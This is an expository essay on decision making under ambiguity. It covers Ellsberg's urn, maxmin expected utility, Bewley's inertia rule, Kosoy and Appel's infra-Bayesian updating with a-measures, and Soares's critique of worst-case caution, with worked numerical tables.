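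No Bayesian can strictly prefer both of these bets to their alternatives. Let *r*, *b* and *y* be its probabilities for the three colours, and let *w* and *l* be its utilities for winning and losing. The expected utility of betting on red exceeds that of betting on black by (*r* − *b*)(*w* − *l*). The expected utility of betting on black or yellow exceeds that of betting on red or yellow by (*b* − *r*)(*w* − *l*), because *y* cancels out. These two amounts add to zero, so they cannot both be positive, whatever the prior and the utility of the prize.

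The choices conflict with one of Savage's axioms, the sure-thing principle, which states that if two acts have the same outcome in some event, changing that shared outcome should not change which act the agent prefers. Here the shared outcome is the payment on yellow, which is nothing in one choice and the prize in the other. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2004), in *Rationality of Belief*, write that the principle looks very compelling but that people often feel comfortable breaking it even after someone has explained it to them. In the urn example, this may be because adding yellow to the bet on black turns an unknown chance into a known one, while adding yellow to the bet on red does the opposite.

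A Bayesian that gives black a probability of 1/3 could still make both choices, because it is indifferent each time. Slightly lowering the payoffs of the bets with known odds removes this possibility. Suppose that, in utility, losing is worth 0, Menu 1 offers 0.95 on red or 1 on black, and Menu 2 offers 0.95 on black or yellow or 1 on red or yellow.

Siniscalchi (2005), in *A Behavioral Characterization of Plausible Priors*, accounts for Ellsberg's pattern with a maxmin agent who gives red a probability of 1/3 and one of the other colours anything from 1/6 to 1/2. If that colour is black, the bets have these values:

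| Menu | Bet | Lower expectation | Value to a Bayesian who knows that *r* = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 on red | 0.317 | 0.317 |
| 1 | 1 on black | 0.167 | *b* |
| 2 | 0.95 on black or yellow | 0.633 | 0.633 |
| 2 | 1 on red or yellow | 0.5 | 1 − *b* |

The maxmin agent takes the 0.95 bet from both menus. A Bayesian takes it from Menu 1 only if *b* is at most 0.317, and from Menu 2 only if *b* is at least 0.367. A Bayesian could therefore make either choice, but not both. The credal set need not be large, since any range for black that extends below 0.317 and above 0.367 is enough.

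Changing the Bayesian's utility function does not help. Suppose the payoffs are sums of money, and the Bayesian values the smaller prize at *a*, the larger one at 1 and a loss at 0. Its choices require *ar* ≥ *b* and *a*(*b* + *y*) ≥ *r* + *y*. The three probabilities sum to one, so adding the two inequalities gives *a* ≥ 1, which means the Bayesian would have to value the smaller prize at least as much as the larger one. This holds for every prior, including those that get the number of red balls wrong.

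Giving the maxmin agent a coin does not help either. Raiffa's coin worked because it mixed two bets with unknown odds that hedged each other, but each of these menus has only one such bet. Tossing a coin between red and black in Menu 1 would only average 0.317 with 0.167. Pearce's lemma still supplies a prior that justifies the agent's choice in each menu, but no single prior justifies both choices. This result requires the agent to consider each menu separately. An agent that made one plan for both would take the two bets that pay 1, because together they pay 1 whichever ball is drawn.

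Within each menu, the maxmin agent behaves like a Bayesian. The worst distribution gives black a probability of 1/6 for every bet that pays at least as much on black as on yellow, and 1/2 for every bet that pays at least as much on yellow as on black. Siniscalchi calls these two distributions plausible priors, because each is the only prior that fits the agent's preferences over one of these groups of bets. Both bets in Menu 1 belong to the first group, and both bets in Menu 2 belong to the second. The agent learns nothing about the urn between the menus, so a Bayesian would have no reason to change its prior.

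### The axioms of Gilboa and Schmeidler

In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1989), Gilboa and Schmeidler found axioms that lead to the maxmin rule. These axioms let us see what the agent gives up. In their framework, an act yields a lottery with known odds in each state, so acts can be mixed. An equal mixture of *f* and *h* gives, in every state, an even chance of *f*'s lottery or *h*'s.

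Bayesian theory in this framework relies on the independence axiom. If an agent prefers *f* to *g*, it must also prefer a mixture of *f* and *h* to the same mixture of *g* and *h*, for any act *h*. Ellsberg's three-colour choices violate this axiom. An equal mixture of the bets on red and yellow gives an even chance of holding the bet on "red or yellow" or holding nothing, and an equal mixture of the bets on black and yellow does the same for the bet on "black or yellow". By independence, anyone who prefers red to black must therefore prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow", but many people choose the reverse.

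Gilboa and Marinacci explain why one might reject the independence axiom. If an agent is indifferent between *f* and *g*, an equal mixture of the two may provide a hedge that mixing *g* with itself cannot. In the urn, a bet of 1 on black and a bet of 1 on yellow each have a lower expectation of 1/6. An equal mixture of the two bets has an expected value of 1/3 under every distribution in the set, whereas mixing the bet on yellow with itself leaves its lower expectation at 1/6. Independence would require the agent to be indifferent between these two mixtures.

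Gilboa and Schmeidler's certainty-independence axiom requires independence only when *h* is constant, meaning that it gives the same lottery in every state. Mixing with a constant act rescales all the payoffs and shifts them by the same amount, so the agent cannot use it to hedge. Under their uncertainty aversion axiom, an agent that is indifferent between two acts likes any mixture of them at least as much as either one. Bayesians also accept the remaining axioms: preferences are complete and transitive, small changes in probability do not cause jumps in preference, an act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall, and the agent is not indifferent between all acts.

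One can see why these axioms produce a minimum by writing each act as a list of utilities, one for each state, and letting *I*(*f*) be the sure utility that the agent considers as good as *f*. Certainty-independence implies that multiplying every utility by a positive number multiplies *I* by that number, and adding a constant to every utility adds that constant to *I*. Uncertainty aversion then makes *I* concave, so the value of a mixture is never below the average of its parts' values. (If the two acts are not equally good, one can add a constant to the worse one to make them so, apply the axiom and then subtract the constant's contribution.) Because *I* is concave, at any given act there is a flat surface that touches *I* and lies on or above it everywhere else. Because *I* scales with the utilities, the height of this surface is a weighted sum of them. The weights cannot be negative,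 since better payoffs never lower *I*, and they must add up to one, since a sure utility of *k* is worth *k*. Each surface is therefore the expected utility under some prior, and *I*(*f*) is the smallest expected utility that any of these priors gives to *f*.

The credal set contains only one distribution exactly when full independence holds. Equivalently, according to Gilboa and Marinacci, a maxmin agent has a single prior if and only if, whenever it is indifferent between two acts, it is also indifferent between them and an equal mixture of them. So if the agent strictly prefers even one mixture to both of the acts in it, no single prior and utility function fit its preferences.

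Giving up full independence complicates choices in practice, because the agent can no longer ignore what two options have in common. For example, whether it prefers to be paid on red or on black depends on what it will receive on yellow. The two axioms that replace independence exclude some reasonable-looking agents. Certainty-independence requires that scaling all payoffs never changes a choice, so it excludes the smooth agent, whose caution fades as the stakes shrink. Siniscalchi notes that the axiom implies a constant level of ambiguity aversion. Uncertainty aversion excludes anyone who likes unknown odds, including people who prefer the unknown urn when there are ten colours.

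### Consistency and reasonable belief

A Bayesian might accept the mathematics and reply that the maxmin agent should change one of its two choices. This reply assumes that Savage's axioms are the standard of rationality. Gilboa and colleagues argue that satisfying the axioms is neither necessary nor sufficient for having reasonable beliefs.

To show that consistency is not sufficient, they imagine a graduate student who is certain that he is one of the best economists in the world. He gives zero probability to being wrong about this, so when he fails his exams and updates by Bayes' rule, he concludes that his professors are not clever enough to recognise his talent. He is deluded, even though he may satisfy all of Savage's axioms.

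Their argument that consistency is not necessary begins with two coins. You have tossed your own coin 1,000 times and seen 500 heads, but you know nothing about a second coin that a stranger shows you. A Bayesian who relies on symmetry gives heads a probability of one half for both, although only the probability for your own coin rests on evidence. Each state could also describe the amount of evidence, but the agent would then need a prior over this larger set of states and would have no more evidence for choosing it. If the states describe everything that could matter, they already include any observation that might have guided the choice of prior.

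The coins have two similar sides, but most important questions lack this symmetry. Gilboa and colleagues suggest that a Martian who knows nothing about wars on Earth would not be justified in giving the next one a 50% chance. People on Earth know too much about war to treat it like a coin toss, but they still can't calculate its frequency from similar cases. Gilboa and Marinacci make the same point about global warming. Someone with no idea how much the temperature will rise might give a 50% chance to a rise of at least 4 degrees. But if they also gave a 50% chance to a rise of at least 5 degrees, they would be giving no chance to a rise between 4 and 5 degrees.

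Among Savage's axioms, Gilboa and colleagues are most suspicious of completeness, which requires the agent to prefer one of any two acts or be indifferent between them. An axiom such as transitivity can help an agent decide, because it lets the agent combine a reason to prefer *f* to *g* and a reason to prefer *g* to *h* into a reason to prefer *f* to *h*. Completeness requires an answer but gives the agent no reason for one. The agent could make all its answers consistent by choosing a prior and calculating from it, but it would still have to decide which prior to choose.

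The usual defence of the axioms is that an agent who breaks them will lose money. If it prefers *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*, a trader could charge it a small fee for each exchange and leave it holding what it started with. Gilboa and colleagues reply that such an agent has misunderstood its situation, because it treats each exchange as final when more are coming. They add that real people would notice long before they were ruined. They also doubt that evolution would eliminate non-Bayesians, because evolution works on situations that recur often, and in those situations agents have enough evidence to form probabilities.

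These arguments work better against requiring a single prior than in support of maxmin. A credal set also needs justification, and the contents of the three-colour urn justify only the range from 0 to 2/3 for black, not the narrower range from 1/6 to 1/2. Siniscalchi's analysis suggests a partial answer. An agent that uses the full range but follows Hurwicz's criterion, with a weight of 3/4 on the worst expected value, ranks every bet on this urn exactly as the maxmin agent with the narrower range does. The agent can therefore keep the set that the evidence supports and express its attitude to ambiguity through the weight. But it still has to choose the weight, and the evidence about the urn does not settle that choice either.

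Gilboa (2014), in *Rationality and the Bayesian Paradigm*, proposes a different test of rationality. A choice is irrational for a person if it embarrasses them after someone analyses it for them without adding new facts. By this test, people who stand by Ellsberg's choices after hearing the sure-thing principle are rational. Gilboa admits that the test depends on culture and education, and that someone who fails to understand an axiom may count as more rational than someone who understands it.

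He also calls a choice objectively rational if the agent can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others cannot convince the agent that it is wrong. Gilboa, Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality*, give axioms under which both kinds of choice come from the same credal set. Choosing *f* over *g* is objectively rational if *f* has at least as high an expected utility as *g* under every distribution in the set, and subjectively rational if *f*'s lowest expected utility across the set is at least as high as *g*'s. The second rule, maxmin, settles the choices on which the distributions disagree.

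### Bewley's alternative

One can instead leave those choices unsettled. Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, first circulated in 1986, drops completeness and keeps full independence. His unanimity rule leaves the agent without a preference whenever the distributions in its credal set disagree. He therefore adds an assumption of inertia, under which the agent stays with its status quo, whatever it was already planning to do, unless a new option is better under every distribution. He defends inertia as consistent with rationality, though not required by it. When new offers come as surprises, inertia also protects the agent from the trader who charges for a circle of exchanges, because the agent accepts only changes that improve its position under every distribution.

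Ellsberg's experiments neither support nor contradict this theory, as Bewley acknowledges. In Menu 1, black may have a higher or lower expected value than the 0.95 bet on red, depending on the distribution, so the agent keeps whichever bet it already holds. The same is true in Menu 2. If the agent starts with both 0.95 bets, it therefore keeps a pair that no Bayesian would choose, though any other starting pair is one that some Bayesian would choose. A maxmin agent chooses both 0.95 bets whichever bets it starts with.

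Insurance shows more clearly how the two kinds of caution differ. Suppose a person will lose 100 if some event happens, the event's probability is between 0.1 and 0.3, and utility equals money. A policy that covers the loss costs 20. The maxmin agent buys it, because its lower expectation is −30 without the policy and −20 with it. The policy's expected payout is between 10 and 30, depending on the distribution, so buying it at 20 is not an improvement under every distribution, and Bewley's agent stays uninsured. If it already had the policy, it would also refuse to sell it for 20. Maxmin caution makes an agent want to reduce its exposure to unknown odds, while Bewley's makes it reluctant to change its position.

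This difference also affects whether people trade. Under either rule, someone who does not face the loss will sell the policy only for more than 30. A maxmin agent who faces the loss will pay up to 30, so a little ordinary risk aversion makes a deal possible. Bewley's agent will pay less than 10, which leaves a wide gap between what buyers offer and what sellers ask. Bewley thought such gaps might explain why many insurance markets do not exist, and he described people with maxmin preferences as "very apt to buy insurance".

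Bewley also points out that a maxmin agent may behave much like a Bayesian unless it starts out equally well off in every state, which limits the case against a single prior. The agent in the insurance example already stands to lose if the event happens, so it values the policy as a Bayesian with a probability of 0.3 would. The same can happen with the urn if the maxmin agent already holds a bet that pays 10 on yellow. Its worst distribution is then the one with the fewest yellow balls, which gives black a probability of 1/2, and none of the bets in the two menus is large enough to change this. The agent takes 1 on black from Menu 1 and 0.95 on black or yellow from Menu 2, as a Bayesian with *b* = 1/2 would. The pair of choices that no single prior can explain therefore comes from an agent that had little or nothing at stake on black or yellow beforehand.

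## The infra-Bayesian case

The economists object to the single prior because the evidence often fails to justify one. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who work on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people want), object to it on computational grounds. They argue that no agent running on a real computer can hold a prior that includes the true world among its hypotheses, so an agent needs hypotheses that leave part of the world unspecified. Their theory, infra-Bayesianism, brings credal sets and the maxmin rule into reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn to act in an unknown environment from observations and rewards. They presented it in 2020 in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, under the forum names Diffractor and Vanessa.

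### A world too complex for the prior

A Bayesian agent starts with a list of hypotheses about how the environment works and a prior over that list. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, calls the setting realizable if the prior gives the true environment a probability above zero. In that case, a theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins shows that the agent's forecasts eventually match the true chances of what it will see, provided it keeps following the same policy. It may stay wrong about what would have happened under a different policy. In a non-realizable setting, the true environment is not among the agent's hypotheses. Bayes' rule only rescales the agent's initial probabilities, so anything that starts at zero stays at zero, and the theorem no longer applies.

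Kosoy and Appel think that every realistic agent is in this position. To compare its hypotheses with its observations, an agent must compute what each one predicts, so each hypothesis has to be easier to compute than the agent itself. The world contains the agent, and perhaps things that are even harder to compute, so none of its hypotheses can describe the world exactly. Gelb calls this obstacle irreflexivity. It also affects an agent that wants to improve itself, since it would need a model of itself. Agents that try to predict each other face the same obstacle, and Kosoy pointed out to Filan (2022), in episode 14 of his podcast on AI safety research, that they cannot all have exact models of one another. In an earlier interview, she told Filan that Bayesian agents "have a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity", because all their hypotheses are easy to compute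 and they give no probability to anything else.

One of Gelb's readers doubted that a learner always needs to be able to simulate the truth. In the reader's example, an agent knows that an unknown function takes any network of points and lines and gives either the size of the largest group of points that are all connected to each other, or the size of the largest group with no connections between them. Nobody knows a fast way to compute either number for large networks. But the agent can find out which function it faces by asking about a network in which every point is connected to every other, where the first function gives the number of points and the second gives one. Someone replied that such cases are contrived, and that nobody could write down a list of hypotheses that is feasible to learn from and also contains an exact description of the universe. Even after identifying the function,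 the agent may be unable to predict its value for the next large network.

### A forecast that never settles

Leaving out the truth need not do much harm if something on the list comes close. Gelb illustrates this with an agent that watches an endless series of coin flips. The agent assumes that the flips are independent, with a fixed but unknown chance of heads, and considers every possible chance equally likely. After *h* heads in *n* flips, Bayes' rule then gives the next flip a probability of heads of

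(*h* + 1) / (*n* + 2),

a formula known as Laplace's rule of succession. If the coin really has a fixed bias, the forecast converges to it. If the flips strictly alternate between heads and tails, the prior is wrong but the forecast converges to 1/2. The agent never notices the pattern, but no fixed chance would describe the flips better.

Now suppose the coin gives one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each block twice as long as the one before.

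| Block just finished | Heads so far | Flips so far | Forecast for heads | Next block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 head | 1 | 1 | 0.667 | 2 tails |
| 2 tails | 1 | 3 | 0.400 | 4 heads |
| 4 heads | 5 | 7 | 0.667 | 8 tails |
| 8 tails | 5 | 15 | 0.353 | 16 heads |
| 16 heads | 21 | 31 | 0.667 | 32 tails |
| 32 tails | 21 | 63 | 0.338 | 64 heads |

Each block is longer than all the earlier ones combined, so the forecast swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever. At the end of each block, the agent gives the higher probability to the outcome that won't occur in the next one. It also grows more confident. After 1,023 flips, it is about 95% sure that the chance of heads is between 0.30 and 0.36, but the next 1,024 flips are all heads.

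The agent could simply add the doubling pattern to its list to repair this failure, but it could not add a pattern too complex for it to compute. Passive forecasters have long-standing guarantees that hold even when no hypothesis is true, but Kosoy and Appel found few for agents whose actions affect what happens. The best result they found for Bayesian inference in this non-realizable setting assumes that the environment is ergodic, which roughly means that its long-run behaviour settles into a stable pattern. The block coin's behaviour never settles, and Kosoy thinks the same is true of most of what is interesting in the real world.

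### Hypotheses that leave things open

An agent that cannot describe the whole environment may still know something about it. Kosoy's standard example is an endless sequence of bits. The agent knows that each even-numbered bit is a fair coin flip and knows nothing about the odd-numbered bits. Its credal set then contains every distribution over sequences in which each even bit is 1 with probability one half given all the earlier bits. The odd bits can follow any rule, including one that no computer could calculate, so most distributions in the set have no short description, even though the set itself does.

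Before any bits appear, the agent can buy bets that cost 50 cents and pay $1.10. Utility equals money.

| The bet wins if | Chance of winning, across the set | Lower expectation, in cents | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit 2 is 1 | 1/2 | +5 | Accept |
| Bit 3 is 1 | 0 to 1 | −50 | Refuse |
| Bit 3 is 0 | 0 to 1 | −50 | Refuse |
| Bit 1 equals bit 2 | 1/2 | +5 | Accept |
| Bit 2 equals bit 3 | 0 to 1 | −50 | Refuse |

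As with the coin of unknown bias, the agent would accept the two bets on bit 3 as a pair. It also accepts the bet that bit 1 equals bit 2, even though it knows nothing about bit 1, because bit 2, like Raiffa's coin, comes up afterwards and matches bit 1 half the time. Bit 2 doesn't protect the agent against bit 3 in this way, because bit 3 comes later and may depend on bit 2.

When the agent can randomise, the theorems of Wald and Pearce supply a prior that lets a Bayesian copy it. But Kosoy and Appel do not assume that the agent has a secure source of randomness. Their agents choose deterministic policies and treat any random number generator as part of the environment, where it might be biased or something else might read its output. An agent with this worry may refuse both sides of a bet, whereas every Bayesian would take one side or the other.

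Filan asked Kosoy what the agent would lose by averaging over the credal set. She replied that any average is a single distribution, which makes definite forecasts about the odd bits and so brings back the original problem. Those forecasts can also distort what the agent learns about the even bits. Suppose a Bayesian considers two hypotheses. Under the first, all the bits are fair. Under the second, 60% of the even bits and 90% of the odd bits are ones. In fact, the even bits are fair and the odd bits are all ones. The odds in favour of the second hypothesis roughly triple every four bits, because it predicts the odd bits much better. The Bayesian becomes certain that 60% of the even bits are ones, even though only half of the even bits it sees are ones.

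A more careful Bayesian could avoid this mistake by considering every combination of a rule for the even bits and a rule for the odd bits, but it would have to know beforehand that the environment divides in this way. The infra-Bayesian agent also needs some hypothesis that divides the world correctly, but it doesn't need a rule for the part it leaves open. It can hold several credal sets, one for each hypothesis about the even bits, and give them ordinary prior probabilities. It then scores a policy by averaging the policy's lower expectations across the sets, weighted by those probabilities. Kosoy says that if the true environment lies in one of the sets, the agent will learn this and exploit it, although bounds on its regret require further conditions.

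The guarantee from taking the minimum holds however complex the true environment is, as long as that environment lies in the set. But the guarantee still depends on the part of the hypothesis that the agent did specify. If the even bits are biased, the true distribution is outside the set, and the minimum no longer bounds what the agent earns.

### Affine measures and infradistributions

A credal set is enough for an agent that chooses a complete policy at the start and follows it, but an agent that revises its beliefs needs more information to reach the same decisions, so Kosoy and Appel attach two extra numbers to each distribution. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives a compact version for problems with finitely many outcomes.

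An affine measure, or a-measure, is a pair (λμ, *b*), where μ is a probability distribution over possible histories, λ is a scale and *b* is an offset. Neither λ nor *b* can be negative. If *f* gives the agent's payoff in each history, between 0 and 1, the a-measure values it at

λ · E_μ[*f*] + *b*.

An infradistribution Ψ is a set of a-measures, and the agent values *f* by the worst of them:

L_Ψ(*f*) = min over (λμ, *b*) in Ψ of { λ · E_μ[*f*] + *b* }.

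The agent chooses the policy that maximizes this. An infradistribution must assign a value of 0 to a sure payoff of 0 and a value of 1 to a sure payoff of 1. The general theory adds technical conditions, including that the set is closed and convex. A credal set is the special case in which every scale is 1 and every offset is 0.

There are two ways to combine infradistributions. An ordinary mixture gives each one a probability, takes one a-measure from each and averages them using those probabilities as weights. The value of a payoff is then the weighted average of its worst-case values under each infradistribution. A Knightian union puts all the a-measures into one set without weights, so the value is the lowest of those worst-case values.

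Whether an agent mixes two hypotheses or takes their union can change what it does. One of Kosoy and Appel's readers asked about an agent that is playing a gambling game when a meteor might fall on it. Suppose that without a meteor, playing is worth 0.8 and calling one's parents is worth 0.5, while with a meteor, playing is worth 0 and a last call home is worth 0.1. An agent that mixes the two hypotheses, with 5% on the meteor, values playing at 0.76 and calling at 0.48, so it plays. An agent that takes their union values playing at 0 and calling at 0.1, so it calls. If the meteor made every action equally worthless, the mixing agent could ignore it, because the meteor hypothesis would add the same amount to the value of every action. An infra-Bayesian agent's pessimism therefore depends on which hypotheses it combines by union. Kosoy and Appel's theory allows both methods, so the person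 who builds the agent has to decide which hypotheses get a probability.

### Keeping count of what did not happen

Suppose the agent makes an observation. Let *L* equal 1 in the histories that are still possible and 0 in those that the observation has ruled out. Let *g* be the payoff that the agent would have received in each history under its policy. The infra-Bayesian update changes every a-measure as follows:

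(λμ, *b*) → (λμ*L*, *b* + λμ((1 − *L*)*g*)).

The first part, λμ*L*, is the old weighted distribution with the ruled-out histories removed. The remaining weights add up to λ times the probability that μ assigned to the observation, and this sum becomes the new scale. If λ was 1 and μ assigned the observation a probability of only 1%, the new scale is 0.01, so the agent's remaining choices can change that distribution's total by at most 0.01.

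In the second part, *b* is the offset accumulated from earlier observations. The factor 1 − *L* picks out the histories that have just been ruled out, and μ((1 − *L*)*g*) is the expected payoff from those histories under μ. Multiplying by λ puts this payoff on the same scale as the rest. The update moves the resulting amount from the uncertain part of the calculation to the fixed part without changing the policy's total value under each a-measure.

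Ellsberg's three-colour urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones, shows why the offset matters. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the agent receives 1. Otherwise, the agent is told that it isn't yellow, guesses red or black, and receives 1 for a correct guess. Let *y* be the probability of yellow, which can be anything from 0 to 2/3. Red has probability 1/3 and black has probability 2/3 − *y*.

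Before the draw, a plan to name black pays on yellow or black, which together have a probability of 2/3 whatever the mix. A plan to name red pays on yellow or red, which together have a probability of 1/3 + *y*, so it guarantees only a 1/3 chance of payment. The agent therefore plans to name black.

The agent then hears "not yellow". Under prior-by-prior updating, it applies Bayes' rule to every distribution in the credal set. The probability of red now lies between 1/3 and 1, and the probability of black between 0 and 2/3. Red has the better worst case, 1/3 against 0, so the agent abandons its plan, even though the plan already allowed for this observation.

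The infra-Bayesian update starts with a scale of 1 and an offset of 0 for each distribution. Since yellow would have paid 1, the offset becomes *y*.

| Probability of yellow (*y*) | New scale (1 − *y*) | Probability of red, given "not yellow" | Offset | Total for red | Total for black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
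| Worst case | | | | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The agent still names black, and the two worst cases are the same as before the draw. Prior-by-prior updating failed because of the urn with no black balls. That urn is the worst one for naming black after "not yellow", but it is also the one most likely to have paid out on yellow, and the offset accounts for that. With the new scales but no offset, red would be worth 1/3 under every distribution and black as little as 0, so the agent would still switch to red.

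After an update, the agent may have to restore the rule that a sure 0 is worth 0 and a sure 1 is worth 1. It subtracts one constant from all the offsets, then divides all the scales and offsets by another. This shifts and stretches the value of every policy in the same way, so it doesn't affect which policy the agent chooses. In the urn example, neither constant changes anything. The agent also doesn't have to update every distribution between *y* = 0 and *y* = 2/3. Aryal and colleagues point out that the update maps straight lines to straight lines, so their program stores only the corners of the set, which here are the first and last rows of the table.

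### The agent's own plan in the other branch

The offset depends on what the agent would have done, as well as on the prizes. Kosoy and Appel show this with a fair coin. The agent sees how it lands and says "heads" or "tails", in one of two environments, with no probability for either:

- In COPY, the agent receives 1 if it names the side that came up and 0 if it doesn't.
- In REVERSE HEADS, it receives 0.5 whenever the coin lands tails. When the coin lands heads, it receives 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

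If the coin lands heads, prior-by-prior updating makes the two answers look equally good, since each earns a reward of 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. But an agent that would have said "tails" on tails has an offset of 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Heads had probability one half in each environment, so a reward of 1 now adds 0.5. Saying "heads" gives totals of 1 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" gives 0.5 and 0.75. The agent says "tails", as its best plan required, because the lower of its two totals is higher for that answer.

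Now suppose the agent would, unwisely, have said "heads" on tails, so its offset in COPY is 0. Saying "heads" then gives totals of 0.5 and 0.25, and saying "tails" gives 0 and 0.75, so "heads" is now the better answer. The coin has landed the same way and the available rewards are the same, but the right answer depends on what the agent would have said if the coin had landed tails.

### Where Bayes' rule comes back

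If the infradistribution contains only one a-measure, the offset stops mattering. Start with a distribution μ, a scale of 1 and an offset of 0, and write *c* for the offset after the update. A payoff *f* in the remaining histories is now worth μ(*Lf*) + *c*. A sure 0 is worth *c*, and a sure 1 is worth μ(*L*) + *c*. Restoring the rule means subtracting *c* and dividing by μ(*L*), which gives

μ(*Lf*) / μ(*L*).

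This is the expected value of *f* after conditioning on the observation by Bayes' rule, and it does not depend on *g*. In the urn, an agent certain that *y* = 1/3 ends up with a weight of 1/3 on each of red and black and an offset of 1/3. Subtracting the offset and dividing by 2/3 gives red and black a probability of 1/2 each, whatever yellow would have paid. A set with several a-measures has no single *c* to subtract, because each a-measure has its own offset, and differences between the offsets can change which a-measure is the worst.

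Aryal and colleagues checked this special case in a simulation. They gave a Bayesian agent and an infra-Bayesian agent with one a-measure the same list of hypotheses, and had both choose repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. When the two agents used the same random numbers, they got identical results in all four versions of the task. This confirms that the program does the algebra correctly, but it is not evidence that sets with more than one a-measure are useful.

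Kosoy told Filan that Gilboa and Schmeidler had already considered an equivalent of this update rule, which they described as a way of ordering policies. She and Appel added the a-measures and a matching description in terms of functions, and connected the rule to reinforcement learning and to problems such as Newcomb's, in which something predicts the agent's choice.

### Why a lost prize should matter

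The dependence on *g* is the hardest part of the theory to accept. If yellow pays *z* instead of 1, a plan to name red guarantees 1/3 and a plan to name black guarantees 2*z*/3, so the agent names black if *z* is more than 1/2 and red if it is less. Now suppose two agents have the same credal set and identically filled urns. Both hear "not yellow", and both can win 1 by naming the right colour. If the first would have received 1 for yellow and the second nothing, the first names black and the second names red. Neither can receive anything for yellow any more, so it seems that this difference should not affect their choices.

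The rule also mixes beliefs with goals. A Bayesian can learn from an observation without knowing the payoffs, and can share its conclusions with an agent that has different goals. An infra-Bayesian agent needs to know its payoffs before it can update, and its offsets are of no use to an agent with different payoffs. It must also keep track of what it would have done in situations that never arose.

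Kosoy's defence is that the agent cared about all the branches when it made its plan. The best plan under maxmin often hedges, accepting less in one branch to avoid doing badly overall. An agent that ignores the other branches once it knows which one it is in will undo the hedge, and so depart from the plan it would have committed to beforehand.

Even before the update, a maxmin agent's choice between red and black depended on what it would receive on yellow. When it learns "not yellow", it must either keep counting a prize it can no longer win or give up its plan. A Bayesian never faces this dilemma, because the payment on yellow never affected its preference between red and black.

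## The case that worst-case caution is misplaced

Even if no Bayesian with one prior and one utility function can behave like a maxmin agent, it doesn't follow that we should want the maxmin agent's behaviour. Nate Soares, who invented Cautious Caul, thinks we should not. He argues in *Knightian uncertainty* (2014) that Caul looks strange because the maxmin rule is strange, and that the rule doesn't provide the kind of caution that attracts people to it.

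### The Game of Drawers

Soares imagines two boxes, each with two drawers. The agent faces one of the boxes without knowing which, and must open drawer A or drawer B.

| Box | Drawer A | Average of A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of winning $99,300 | $3 | $2 for certain |
| 2 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of winning $99,500 | $5 | $10 for certain |

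The agent knows the odds inside the drawers but has no grounds for giving either box a probability, so its credal set includes every probability from 0 to 1 for Box 1. If utility equals money, the lower expectation is $3 for drawer A and $2 for drawer B. A maxmin agent therefore opens drawer A, which gives it a 99% chance of losing $1,000 whichever box it faces. Soares expects that most people would open drawer B.

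The agent still chooses drawer A even if it can toss a coin to decide. If it opens drawer A with probability *t*, it expects 2 + *t* dollars from Box 1 and 10 − 5*t* dollars from Box 2. The first amount is smaller for every *t*, so the agent's rule is to make 2 + *t* as large as possible, which means setting *t* = 1. A Bayesian whose utility equals money would open drawer A only if it gave Box 1 a probability above 5/6.

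But the example counts dollars as utility, which Soares warns against elsewhere in the essay. A maxmin agent can dislike large losses as much as any Bayesian does. Suppose it owns $10,000 and its utility is the logarithm of its wealth. Drawer A is then about as bad as a certain loss of $770 in either box, so the agent opens drawer B. It would prefer drawer A only if it owned more than about $50 million.

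If the payoffs in the table are in units of utility, they already account for how bad losing is. The 99% chance of a loss is then no reason to avoid drawer A, and a Bayesian who was sure of facing Box 1 would open that drawer too. The maxmin agent can still be criticized for giving up 5 units in Box 2 to gain 1 unit in Box 1 without evidence that Box 1 is more likely. It also guards only against the uncertainty in its credal set, which here is about which box it faces, and judges the gamble inside the drawer by its expected utility. Soares calls this being "excessively defensive and excessively reckless at the same time".

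A defender of maxmin can accept this description but reject the word "reckless". When the agent knows the odds, it maximizes expected utility, which is the standard rule, and it departs from that rule only when it doesn't know them. People who want protection against bad outcomes in general must build it into the utility function, whichever rule they follow.

### What caution costs

Soares thinks caution belongs only in the utility function. He considers a choice between $100 for certain and a roll of a thousand-sided die, which costs him $898 if it shows a 1 and pays $101 otherwise. The die is worth a tenth of a cent more on average, but he takes the $100 because losing $898 would hurt him more than the extra dollars would help. If the same numbers were units of utility, they would already reflect that hurt, and he would roll the die.

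Soares treats large bets on a coin of unknown bias the same way. One bet costs $1,000,000 and pays $2,000,001 on heads, and a second has the same cost and payout but wins on tails. He would refuse either bet alone but accept both together for a certain gain of $1. A maxmin agent would choose the same way, but Soares's reason would also make him refuse either bet alone on a coin he knew to be fair. He sees no reason to treat the two coins differently, so he is not troubled that his utility function cannot distinguish them.

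Soares thinks that the maxmin agent simply loses money on small bets, and he would ask it, "Why ain't you rich?" Suppose somebody offers the 50-cent bet that pays $1.10 on one side of each of 10,000 coins. Half of the coins have a 0.4 chance of heads and half a 0.6 chance, and the side on offer is unrelated to the bias. An agent that accepts every bet gains about $500, while a maxmin agent that considers each coin separately refuses them all and gains nothing.

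The answer changes if the person offering the bets knows the coins and always offers the worse side. Accepting every bet then loses about $600. Soares replies that a Bayesian with reason to suspect this would also refuse, and could start accepting again if the suspicion proved wrong. He thinks a maxmin agent, by contrast, has to stay defensive even in a benign environment. But an infra-Bayesian agent is less rigid than he supposes, because it can hold several credal sets and learn which fits. His reply also assumes that the Bayesian has a hypothesis about the hostile bookmaker, whereas Kosoy's argument for credal sets starts from environments that the agent cannot describe.

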